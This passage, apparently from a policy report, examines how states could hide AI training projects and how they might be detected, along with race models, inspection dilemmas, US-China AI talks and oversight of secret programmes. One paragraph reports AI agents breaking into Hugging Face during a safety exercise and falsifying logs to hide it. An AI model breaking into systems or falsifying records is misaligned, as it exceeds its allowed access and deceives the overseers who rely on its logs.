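| 10,000 | 15 MW | 4 years | 5×10²⁵ | Cooling plant unusual for the building's size |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | 40 years | 5×10²⁴ | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | 400 years | 5×10²³ | Fits in a 12-metre container |

The state could also divide the work among several sites. Normally the chips in a training run exchange so much data that they have to be close together. Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, describes a Google DeepMind method that cuts the required bandwidth about a hundredfold with little loss of quality. The newsletter argues that this kind of training would make it less useful to watch large data centres, which many policies rely on. But DeepMind tested the method on models with billions of parameters (weights), while the largest models are thought to have far more. Each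 extra site would also need its own building and staff, so there would be more chances for someone to notice one of them.

### Looking for buildings, power and chips

Satellites are the obvious tool for finding a large site because they can observe a country without its permission. An AI data centre's building is hard to recognise, but its cooling equipment is distinctive. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100s could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres and would need a row of cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them at such a small building would stand out.

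The method works much less well below about 10 MW. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, it identified every site above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their threshold rests on this single open study. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better, but nobody was trying to hide the test sites, and a state could put its chips in a converted factory that already had heavy cooling equipment.

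Heat is harder to hide than a building's appearance. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the site in the example has to get rid of about 150 MW day and night. Infrared cameras on satellites or aircraft may detect this heat, but they can't show what produced it, and a state could disguise the source by building next to a power station or steelworks. Aircraft get a closer view than satellites, but the state can refuse them access to its airspace.

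Moving the site underwater would hide the building and most of its heat. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could train a model on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s this way, but only under demanding conditions. Large training runs currently need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult on the seabed. Heat sensors would probably work only in very shallow or calm water. The best chance to detect such a site would be during construction, since few firms make suitable pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. Underground sites could also be detected during excavation, although *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a buried data centre may be hard to tell from other underground construction.

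Power records could reveal a site that satellites missed. Most buildings use less electricity at night, while a training run uses a large and nearly constant amount of power for months. But aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines do too. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each, which is half the load in the example. Power records would therefore give an inspector a list of possible sites, but the inspector would still need to visit them.

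The larger problem is that the state under suspicion often controls the records. It could also generate its own power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a military knows how to build a compact power source large enough for this project.

Tracing the chips avoids some of these difficulties. One company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. These companies' sales records can link most chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips in the worldwide count have a known corporate owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million, which is ten times the number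 in the example, as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

Knowing who bought a chip doesn't reveal where it is or what it is used for. The research group Epoch AI, which keeps a public catalogue of frontier data centres, located facilities holding only about 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, though it looked only for large facilities. A government can also buy chips through a contractor, and the sale will look like any other.

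Smuggling makes sales records even less reliable. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Even the low estimate is nearly three times what the example requires. Smuggling on this scale shows that large numbers of chips can disappear from the legal market even when the US government is trying to control where they go. It is not evidence of a secret state project, because Chinese companies have strong commercial reasons to want the chips.

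### Staff, informants and spies

Researchers can attract attention when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, inferred that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin about it. Someone could check today whether AI specialists have stopped publishing, or whether many of them have moved to a government contractor in a remote town.

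If researchers stopped publishing, it would be less revealing now than in 1942. Frontier companies already keep much of their research private, so a researcher who stops publishing has most likely joined one of them. A secret project inside a company would also not require anyone to change jobs.

Large teams are still hard to keep silent. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 529 to Meta's Llama 3, and the lists probably left out many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Any of them might report a secret project, sell information about it or mention it to a friend. Informants can also explain what a building is for, which is often unclear from a photograph. But nobody can plan when an informant will come forward. A state could also make leaks less likely by keeping the team small, choosing people for their loyalty and watching them closely.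 If AI systems take over more of the research, the state will need fewer people, leaving fewer potential informants.

Cyber espionage can reveal projects that leave no unusual physical signs, including those inside companies. A spy with access to a company's network might find training plans, results or a government contract. But a careful project would keep its most important machines off outside networks, so a failure to find such documents would not show that no project exists.

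A secret project could also be found without the public learning of it. An intelligence agency that discovers a rival's project may keep quiet to protect its source or to copy the work. Two governments could each know about the other's secret AI project while newspapers reported no evidence of either.

### Two secrets that lasted

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how large a secret project can become. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty that bans such weapons. Over the next two years its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation they presented as a civilian producer of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat and related institutes later employed tens of thousands of people.

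Western governments had reasons to suspect that the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Satellites could photograph suspicious buildings, but a vaccine plant can look much like a weapons plant. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than Western governments had believed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

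A data centre is as ambiguous as a vaccine plant, since the same chips can forecast the weather or train a secret model. The Soviet case suggests that a secret project would not necessarily come to light just because thousands of people knew about it. The comparison is limited, because Soviet citizens had much less freedom to talk or travel than most AI researchers do. The Soviet Union could also make its own fermenters, while nearly every country needs foreign companies to supply its most advanced AI chips.

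GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed public-key cryptography in the early 1970s but did not publicly reveal its work until 1997. The technique now protects most internet payments. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle send each other secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a second method soon afterwards. American researchers independently published similar methods in 1976 and 1977.

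No satellite or power meter could have found GCHQ's work, because it needed only a few mathematicians. A small group inside an agency might likewise find a better way to train AI, which could reduce the size of the site the agency needed. GCHQ kept its work secret for 27 years, but others made the same discovery within a few years. A state that hides a discovery for decades can still lose its lead if companies and universities are working on the same problem.

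Historians know about both cases because somebody eventually talked. Secrets that never came out are missing from the record, so these examples can't show how often large projects stay secret.

### Checks that states could agree to

Most of these detection methods would work better if states agreed to mutual inspections. In a RAND working paper, Baker and colleagues write that inspectors need both to verify what a state does with its declared chips and to confirm that it has no large undeclared collection of chips or undeclared uses of known ones.

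The paper proposes six largely independent methods, which it calls layers:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- protected ways for employees to report violations
- interviews with staff
- each state's own intelligence work

A state that wanted to cheat would have to evade all six. The proposal treats satellite images only as a supplement, because a determined state could hide from them.

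The sensors could help with the difficult case of a secret project inside a company. The company would declare every job its chips had run, and inspectors would repeat a sample of the work on computers that both sides trusted. They would then compare the declared work with the amount of computing implied by the power readings. If the declared jobs accounted for only 80 percent of the computing, the company would have to explain the other 20 percent. Inspectors might detect a secret run on a tenth of the chips this way if the measurements were accurate enough. They could do these checks without seeing the company's model weights if the trusted computers released only the results.

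Much of the equipment for detecting a secret project doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to defeat it. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and protection for informants could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose its staff carefully.

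Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on monitoring known sites. They think it is harder to find chips that a state hid before it signed. New chips are easier to control because they come from a small number of factories, and inspectors could follow each one to its destination. They conclude that if a state actively concealed its existing chips, inspectors could not rule out a hidden site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

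Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a more optimistic estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A scenario describes a deal between the United States and China. The group estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent of today's 20.2 million chips is about 300,000, enough to finish the run in the example in 48 days. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it is still substantially uncertain about them.

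### How long could a project stay hidden?

These estimates are more about how much a state could hide than how long it could keep it hidden. The time matters because a project has to stay hidden during construction as well as training. Suppose construction takes 18 months and training another five, and a rival has the same chance of discovering the project each month. If that chance is 2 percent, the project has a 63 percent chance of finishing undetected. At 5 percent a month this falls to 31 percent, and at 10 percent to 9 percent.

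Nobody knows the monthly chance of detection, and it would not stay constant. It would probably be highest while builders were digging the foundations, connecting the power and bringing in thousands of servers. A state that converted an existing data centre could skip much of that period. If it had to hide only the five months of training, even a 5 percent monthly risk would leave it a 77 percent chance of staying undetected.

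A rival would also need to find the project before the run ended. After day 145, the state could switch off the chips, copy the weights onto a few drives and move the drives elsewhere. Inspectors who arrived a month later might find the building, the cooling towers and all 100,000 chips, but not know where the model was.

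## How does secrecy change competition between states?

Secrecy can make a race between states more or less dangerous, depending on what it hides and what rivals assume about what is hidden. A state that can't see how close its rival is may have less reason to cut corners on safety, but it may also prepare for a rival much stronger than the real one. Secrecy also makes agreements harder, because neither side can check whether the other is keeping its promises.

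### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be any value from 0 to a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

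A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, *µ*, determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At *µ* = 2, the largest possible difference in capability is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

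The two-team model has three versions, which differ in what the teams know. The solution to each is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the no-information case, neither team knows any capability, even its own. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. The cut also adds risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/2. The gain and loss balance at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*). If that value exceeds 1, both teams choose full safety.

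**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability *c* wins with probability *c*/*µ*, so a strong team has more to lose from extra risk. Balancing gain against cost as before gives *s* = *c*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1. Weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too.

When information is public, both teams know the gap between them, *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the other team must set its safety at least *Δ* below the leader's level, *s*. Winning that way is worth at most *s* − *Δ*, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The other team gains from overtaking only if *s* is above *Δ*/*e*, so the leader sets *s* to *Δ*/*e*, or to full safety if the gap is large enough. When the gap is tiny, the leader takes almost no precautions.

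Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall chance of disaster.

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The second and third rows show how knowing a rival's capability can raise the danger. Under private information, a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities grows. Under public information, a disaster is likely if the teams are close in capability, even if both are strong.

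Armstrong and colleagues' summary, that danger increases the more teams know, is broader than their formulas support. In the last row, public information is safer than private information. At that level of enmity, private information is safer only when *µ* is above about 1.7. Having no information is never more dangerous than having private or public information, but a state can hardly choose not to know its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which would make agreements between teams harder to reach.

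### When disclosure helps

In that model, the higher score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter, *m*, measures how reliably a lead in performance produces a win. The leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × lead)), so a lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance at *m* = 1, 65 percent at *m* = 6 and 88 percent at *m* = 20.

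Luck reduces the temptation to cut corners on safety, because doing so no longer guarantees a win. The effect is strongest on rivals who know they are equally capable, since they had the most to gain from a small advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high, meaning that luck matters little. In the example they plot, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities up to 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of *m* = 6.

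Disclosure also helps if it reveals a wide gap, because the weaker state may see no point in racing. Similarly, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related model, a laggard that is not very capable or only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a state may not know before it discloses whether the gap is wide or narrow.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the narrow case with the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957. President Eisenhower made speed a high priority in the American satellite programme only after the launch, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit by the end of January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons programme, completed its first bomb in 1979 and built five more by 1990 without setting off a race with its rivals. These cases show how the mechanism could work but don't test it, because the researchers picked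 them as illustrations.

In AI, the gap between the United States and China may be narrow enough to make disclosure risky. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to *US, China plan AI incident channel*, an article from the US-funded broadcaster Voice of America. How decisive winning would be is harder to judge. Sacks's description of five companies with similar models and no outright winner suggests it would not be very decisive, while Trump's claim that whoever wins super intelligence "wins" suggests it would be. Because states act on what they believe, talk of a single winner could make disclosure more dangerous whether or not it is accurate.

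A secret project that is losing the race can still endanger everyone else if its tests can cause a disaster. In a version of the model where each state contributes half of the overall safety and neither knows its own capability, an enmity of 0.9 cuts safety to 55 percent of what it would otherwise be, unless safety was already at its maximum. Each state bears the whole disadvantage of its own caution but shares the benefit.

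### The missile gap

In both models, states know at least the range of capabilities a rival might have. Real officials can get that range badly wrong, and secrecy makes their mistakes harder to correct. Officials also have reason to plan for the high end of an estimate, because missing a real threat usually looks worse than preparing for an imaginary one. This can create a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions look like threats to another, which then takes precautions of its own.

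The "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, is an example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev declared that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the United States would give up the race and accept Soviet demands. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had 40.

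Secrecy made this error possible because American officials could not easily check Khrushchev's boast against what his factories produced. The Air Force also had an interest in high estimates because it would operate many of the new missiles. But it could not have defended those estimates for long if both sides had published reliable counts.

In the race model, overestimating a rival can lead a state to take fewer precautions. Suppose that enmity is 1, the leader has a capability of 2 and its rival has 1. If both know this, the gap is 1 and the leader takes full precautions. If false intelligence convinces the leader that the rival has 1.8, it believes the gap is only 0.2 and lowers its safety level to 0.2. It still wins easily, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

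States do not always compete less once they know the gap between them is wide. The United States knew by 1961 that it was ahead of the Soviet Union, but by 1965 it had built more than 1,000 missiles. The government may have expected the Soviet Union to catch up, and a large weapons programme is hard to stop once it has factories and political supporters. The missile gap is good evidence that secrecy can encourage worst-case estimates, but weaker evidence that disclosure would have prevented the build-up.

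Fear of coming second can push states to race toward AGI even when they all understand the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner gains a sizeable advantage and a catastrophe would harm everyone. Waiting to make a risky investment usually becomes more valuable as the potential loss grows, but players in this model can end up racing however large the catastrophe might be. A state gains little by holding back if it expects its rival to take the same risk. Secrecy can strengthen that expectation because neither side can show convincingly that it has slowed down.

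### Inspections that reveal too much

States could avoid these problems by letting each other inspect their research. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why they seldom do. An agreement needs enough transparency to detect cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

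Suppose one state agrees not to train models above a certain size, and another state inspects it for compliance. The first state gains 40 if it cheats undetected and loses 60 if it is caught, so a 40 percent chance of detection is enough to deter it. The inspecting state values the agreement at 20, and will break it if what its inspectors learn would be worth more than 20 in an attack.

| Inspection | Chance of catching cheating | Value of the information in an attack |
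|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites only | 25% | 0 |
| Power meters and chip counts | 60% | 15 |
| Full access to sites and records | 95% | 30 |

The middle option works in this example. If successful cheating were worth 120 instead of 40, the chance of detection would have to be at least 67 percent. Only full access would make detection that likely, but that access would give the inspecting state too strong a reason to attack. So the agreement would fail, even though both states might be better off with it.

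Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. For example, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspectors could therefore never fully reassure other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to ensure that Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its own weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

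During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. In rare cases, such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they accepted inspections when they judged that the visits would reveal little beyond compliance. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, especially hawks who oppose any agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have a strong case mainly because states refuse inspections intrusive enough to deter cheating. Both explanations can apply to the same failed negotiation, so these cases don't show how much each contributed.

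Inspections have to be more intrusive when a technology is small, spread across many sites or hard to tell from its civilian version, and they are more dangerous when other secrets are kept in the same place. AI looks like a difficult case by these criteria, partly because training methods, model weights and military applications may all sit in one data centre. States also don't want an agreement to restrict useful civilian technology, a dilemma that *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines for arms control in general.

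The problem would be milder at a commercial data centre than at a military laboratory, where inspectors might learn about much more than AI. It would also be milder if inspectors could check the amount of training without seeing the model, though much of the equipment for this is still unproven.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 proposal, relies on deterrence instead of inspections. States would threaten to sabotage AI projects that might put a rival far ahead. A state that expected to lose its data centre before finishing such a project would have less reason to start one.

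The threat works only if a state knows that its rival's project exists, where it is and roughly how close it is to success. Timing has mattered in earlier arms races too. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which the estimated time until a state finishes a weapon predicts preventive war better than the existence of the programme does. That estimate would be especially hard for outsiders to make for AI.

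Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. A state might watch 20 large data centres, one of which is training a decisive system. If its methods flag the dangerous site 80 percent of the time and each harmless one 10 percent of the time, they would flag an average of 0.8 dangerous sites and 1.9 harmless ones, so about 70 percent of the flagged sites would be harmless. A state that sabotaged every flagged site would mostly attack ordinary data centres, and its victims might retaliate.

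The threat of sabotage could also increase secrecy, since a state that fears it has more reason to hide or disperse its project. Sabotage may come too late if the developers have already copied the finished model elsewhere. There is no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and two governments that chose different points could start a conflict by accident.

A defender of sabotage deterrence could reply that it doesn't need perfect intelligence about rivals' projects. The largest training projects are hard to hide from a capable intelligence agency, and even a moderate chance of losing billions of dollars' worth of chips might make a government hesitate. States already spy on each other and attack each other's networks, so the threat requires no new treaty or trust. A state that wanted to avoid an attack might let its rivals see that it was not close to superintelligence.

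These replies are most convincing for very large projects that depend on a few known sites. They don't help much against a small team that has found a far more efficient method. They also don't remove Coe and Vaynman's problem, because the information that would reassure a rival about a project could also help the rival sabotage it.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US government has rejected global governance of AI at the United Nations. It has been more willing to talk directly to China, although it doesn't want to share its technological lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI before others. By that definition, a racing state avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its competitors. American policy does some of both, but this doesn't prove that AGI is the goal, since a government that wanted only commercial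 or military advantage could do the same.

The United States and China have struggled to discuss AI without discussing who is ahead. After high-level talks in California in 2023, they sent delegations to Switzerland in 2024. The Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". The two sides still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

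Talks resumed in 2026 after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose strong hacking abilities alarmed both governments. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for incidents. China's government confirmed both the next day but called the technology "AI". The two governments scheduled their next exchange for November or earlier, according to their statements, reprinted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said a first AI dialogue had already taken place during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

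The incident channel would avoid some difficulties of inspections, because each state would report accidents without opening its laboratories. Paul Triolo told VOA that a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. One such incident occurred in 2026, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

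Triolo said that both governments would first need to require AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the notification channel. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A government that reported an agent's escape from its test environment would also reveal to the other government what the agent could do.

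The channel would work least well for secret projects. If an unacknowledged programme caused an accident, the state responsible could warn its rival only by revealing something about the programme. It might instead say nothing or invent another cause, as Soviet officials did after the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. Neither government's September statement mentions secret work.

In November, before travelling to Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue there should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But on 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign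 and commerce ministries opposed the new rules.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

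The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The promise goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons but is harder to check, because each state would have to show the other how its armed forces make decisions, and both have strong reasons to keep that secret.

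## Who can oversee secret programmes?

Congress has a right to hear about almost any secret American programme and can cut off the programme's funding. But its members depend on what officials tell them, and officials describe the most sensitive programmes to only a handful of members. Auditors, inspectors general, judges and journalists sometimes find things that Congress has missed, but most of them can't stop a programme, and few have staff who can test an AI system.

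### Congress and the small briefings

The armed services committees write the law that authorises the Pentagon's programmes. The intelligence committees do the same for the spy agencies, and the appropriations committees decide how much money each programme gets. The Pentagon must report to the armed services and appropriations committees every year on its special access programmes, and must notify them at least 30 days before starting a new one. The committees have no formal veto during those 30 days, so they usually stop a programme by refusing to fund it.

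Congress sometimes withholds funding. The Army developed a command network called NGC2 on its own, and Congress held back half of the project's continued funding until the Pentagon explained the Army's spending plans and showed with "high assurance" that the network was secure, according to The Washington Times (2026). Withholding funding is the strongest power any overseer has, but Congress often discovers such projects only after they have begun and need more money.

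The defence authorisation act of December 2025 gave the committees more to examine. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) describes provisions that let Congress see the Pentagon's legal analysis of autonomous weapons and require each intelligence agency to track whether its AI systems are safe and lawful. The Pentagon must also write a framework for assessing its major AI systems. Kraus suspects this framework will be less cautious than the law's wording suggests, because the Pentagon's strategy is for officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

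The president can limit briefings on covert action (secret operations to influence events abroad) to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in both chambers and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Secret AI research would more likely come under the rules for waived special access programmes, which the Pentagon describes only to the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees.

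Briefing only a few lawmakers can leave them with almost no ability to oversee a programme. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended such a briefing on the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance of Americans. He then wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the programme without advice. He wrote the letter by hand because he could not share the matter with a typist. The surveillance continued, and the public learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005. A senator briefed on a secret AI project today would need technical advice even more.

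### Auditors and inspectors general

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its staff with security clearances can examine classified work, but GAO can only recommend changes. If an agency refuses to hand over records, GAO can sue, except over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. It therefore has much more power to obtain records from the Pentagon than from the CIA.

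Inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate and can usually see more than GAO. But the defence secretary can halt an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general to protect national security, though Congress must be told. A president can also remove an inspector general. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

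The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's governance and purchasing. The evaluation made two recommendations to the office, which had already carried out one and had agreed to deal with the other. The inspector general published the evaluation with passages blacked out.

### Courts, journalists and whistleblowers

A judge can order the government to stop a programme only if someone sues, and people harmed by a secret programme may not know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to secret surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was watching them.

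Even a plaintiff who can show harm may be denied evidence that the government says is secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilian engineers killed in a bomber crash asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it as a military secret, though no judge had read it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and hardly mentioned the secret equipment on board. Judges have usually deferred to such secrecy claims since the ruling.

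Journalists can publish what sources give them, but they cannot compel anyone to answer. The Intercept had to sue to get even partial copies of the Pentagon's AI contracts. Journalists' sources risk prison under the Espionage Act, and courts have not let defendants argue that a leak served the public.

Instead of leaking, intelligence employees and contractors can legally take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence missed that deadline for a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after government lawyers told him he did not have to send it. The committees learned from the inspector general that the complaint existed. This route works best for an identifiable abuse. An engineer who merely thinks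 a model is unreliable may struggle to meet the legal definition of an urgent concern.

### Britain and China

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament does much of this work in Britain. Its nine members, whom the prime minister nominates and Parliament appoints, oversee MI5, MI6, GCHQ and parts of other departments, including Defence Intelligence. They can see secret material that other parliamentary committees can't. But ministers may withhold information, and the committee normally can't examine a current operation and does not control any agency's budget. The prime minister can also remove passages from its reports. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, then prime minister, in October 2019, but it was not published until July 2020, after a general election. The committee's remit would cover secret AI research at GCHQ but not in most of the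 Ministry of Defence.

China's overseers work for the party that runs the programmes. The Communist Party's discipline inspectors have more power than any American inspector general. They can detain almost any official and read almost anything, and they have a counterpart in the military. In 2022 they investigated several managers of the state's main semiconductor fund. In 2024 the party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister, for bribery. He had earlier run the department that buys weapons.

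The published charges in such cases concern corruption and disloyalty. A manager who spent the budget honestly on an unsafe AI system might face little risk of punishment by the discipline inspectors, although this is an inference, since they don't publish their files. China also has no opposition legislators or independent courts that could challenge a system the leadership itself wants.

### What GAO found at the Pentagon

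Overseers depend heavily on what an agency knows about itself. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI work left out classified activities, which officials promised to fix in later phases. The Pentagon has carried out six of GAO's seven recommendations. The seventh was to define which parts of the department are responsible for what in AI. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that by April 2027, five years after GAO asked. Another GAO recommendation, to set a timeline for working out who belongs to the Pentagon's AI workforce, was still open in September 2025.

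GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (February 2026) examined how the Pentagon manages its technology investments. Bloomberg Tax's *Pentagon's Tech Czar Warned of Innovation Mismatch by Watchdog* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, had little guarantee that Army, Navy and Air Force research matched his priorities. According to The Washington Times, tracking a project's money and progress often depended on "who you know".

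By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October. GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, whose work included recognising targets and processing surveillance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field. More worryingly, four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to represent all 378 uses. Still, the answers matter because they came from the people building the systems, whom an outside overseer would normally ask first.

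The office responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the office's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026, and that its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but had done neither by 22 October.

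The standard for responsible AI has also changed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy under which, as GAO describes it, responsible AI means using models without company policies that might limit lawful military uses. A future audit could find that projects fully comply with this standard even if they fall short of the 2021 principles that GAO asked about in its survey.

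In November the Pentagon failed its ninth annual financial audit in a row, although 14 of its 25 separately audited parts passed, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026). The auditors could not get enough evidence to judge the accounts, which does not show that money was stolen. IBTimes UK's *Pete Hegseth Urged To Grant Fraud Crackdown Powers* describes a report of 30 November in which the GAO found no documents giving the Pentagon's chief financial officer the power to make the Army, Navy and Air Force follow financial policy. That report is not about AI, but it makes it harder to believe that anyone at the centre of the Pentagon could quickly produce a complete account of its AI spending, secret or otherwise.

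### The double black box

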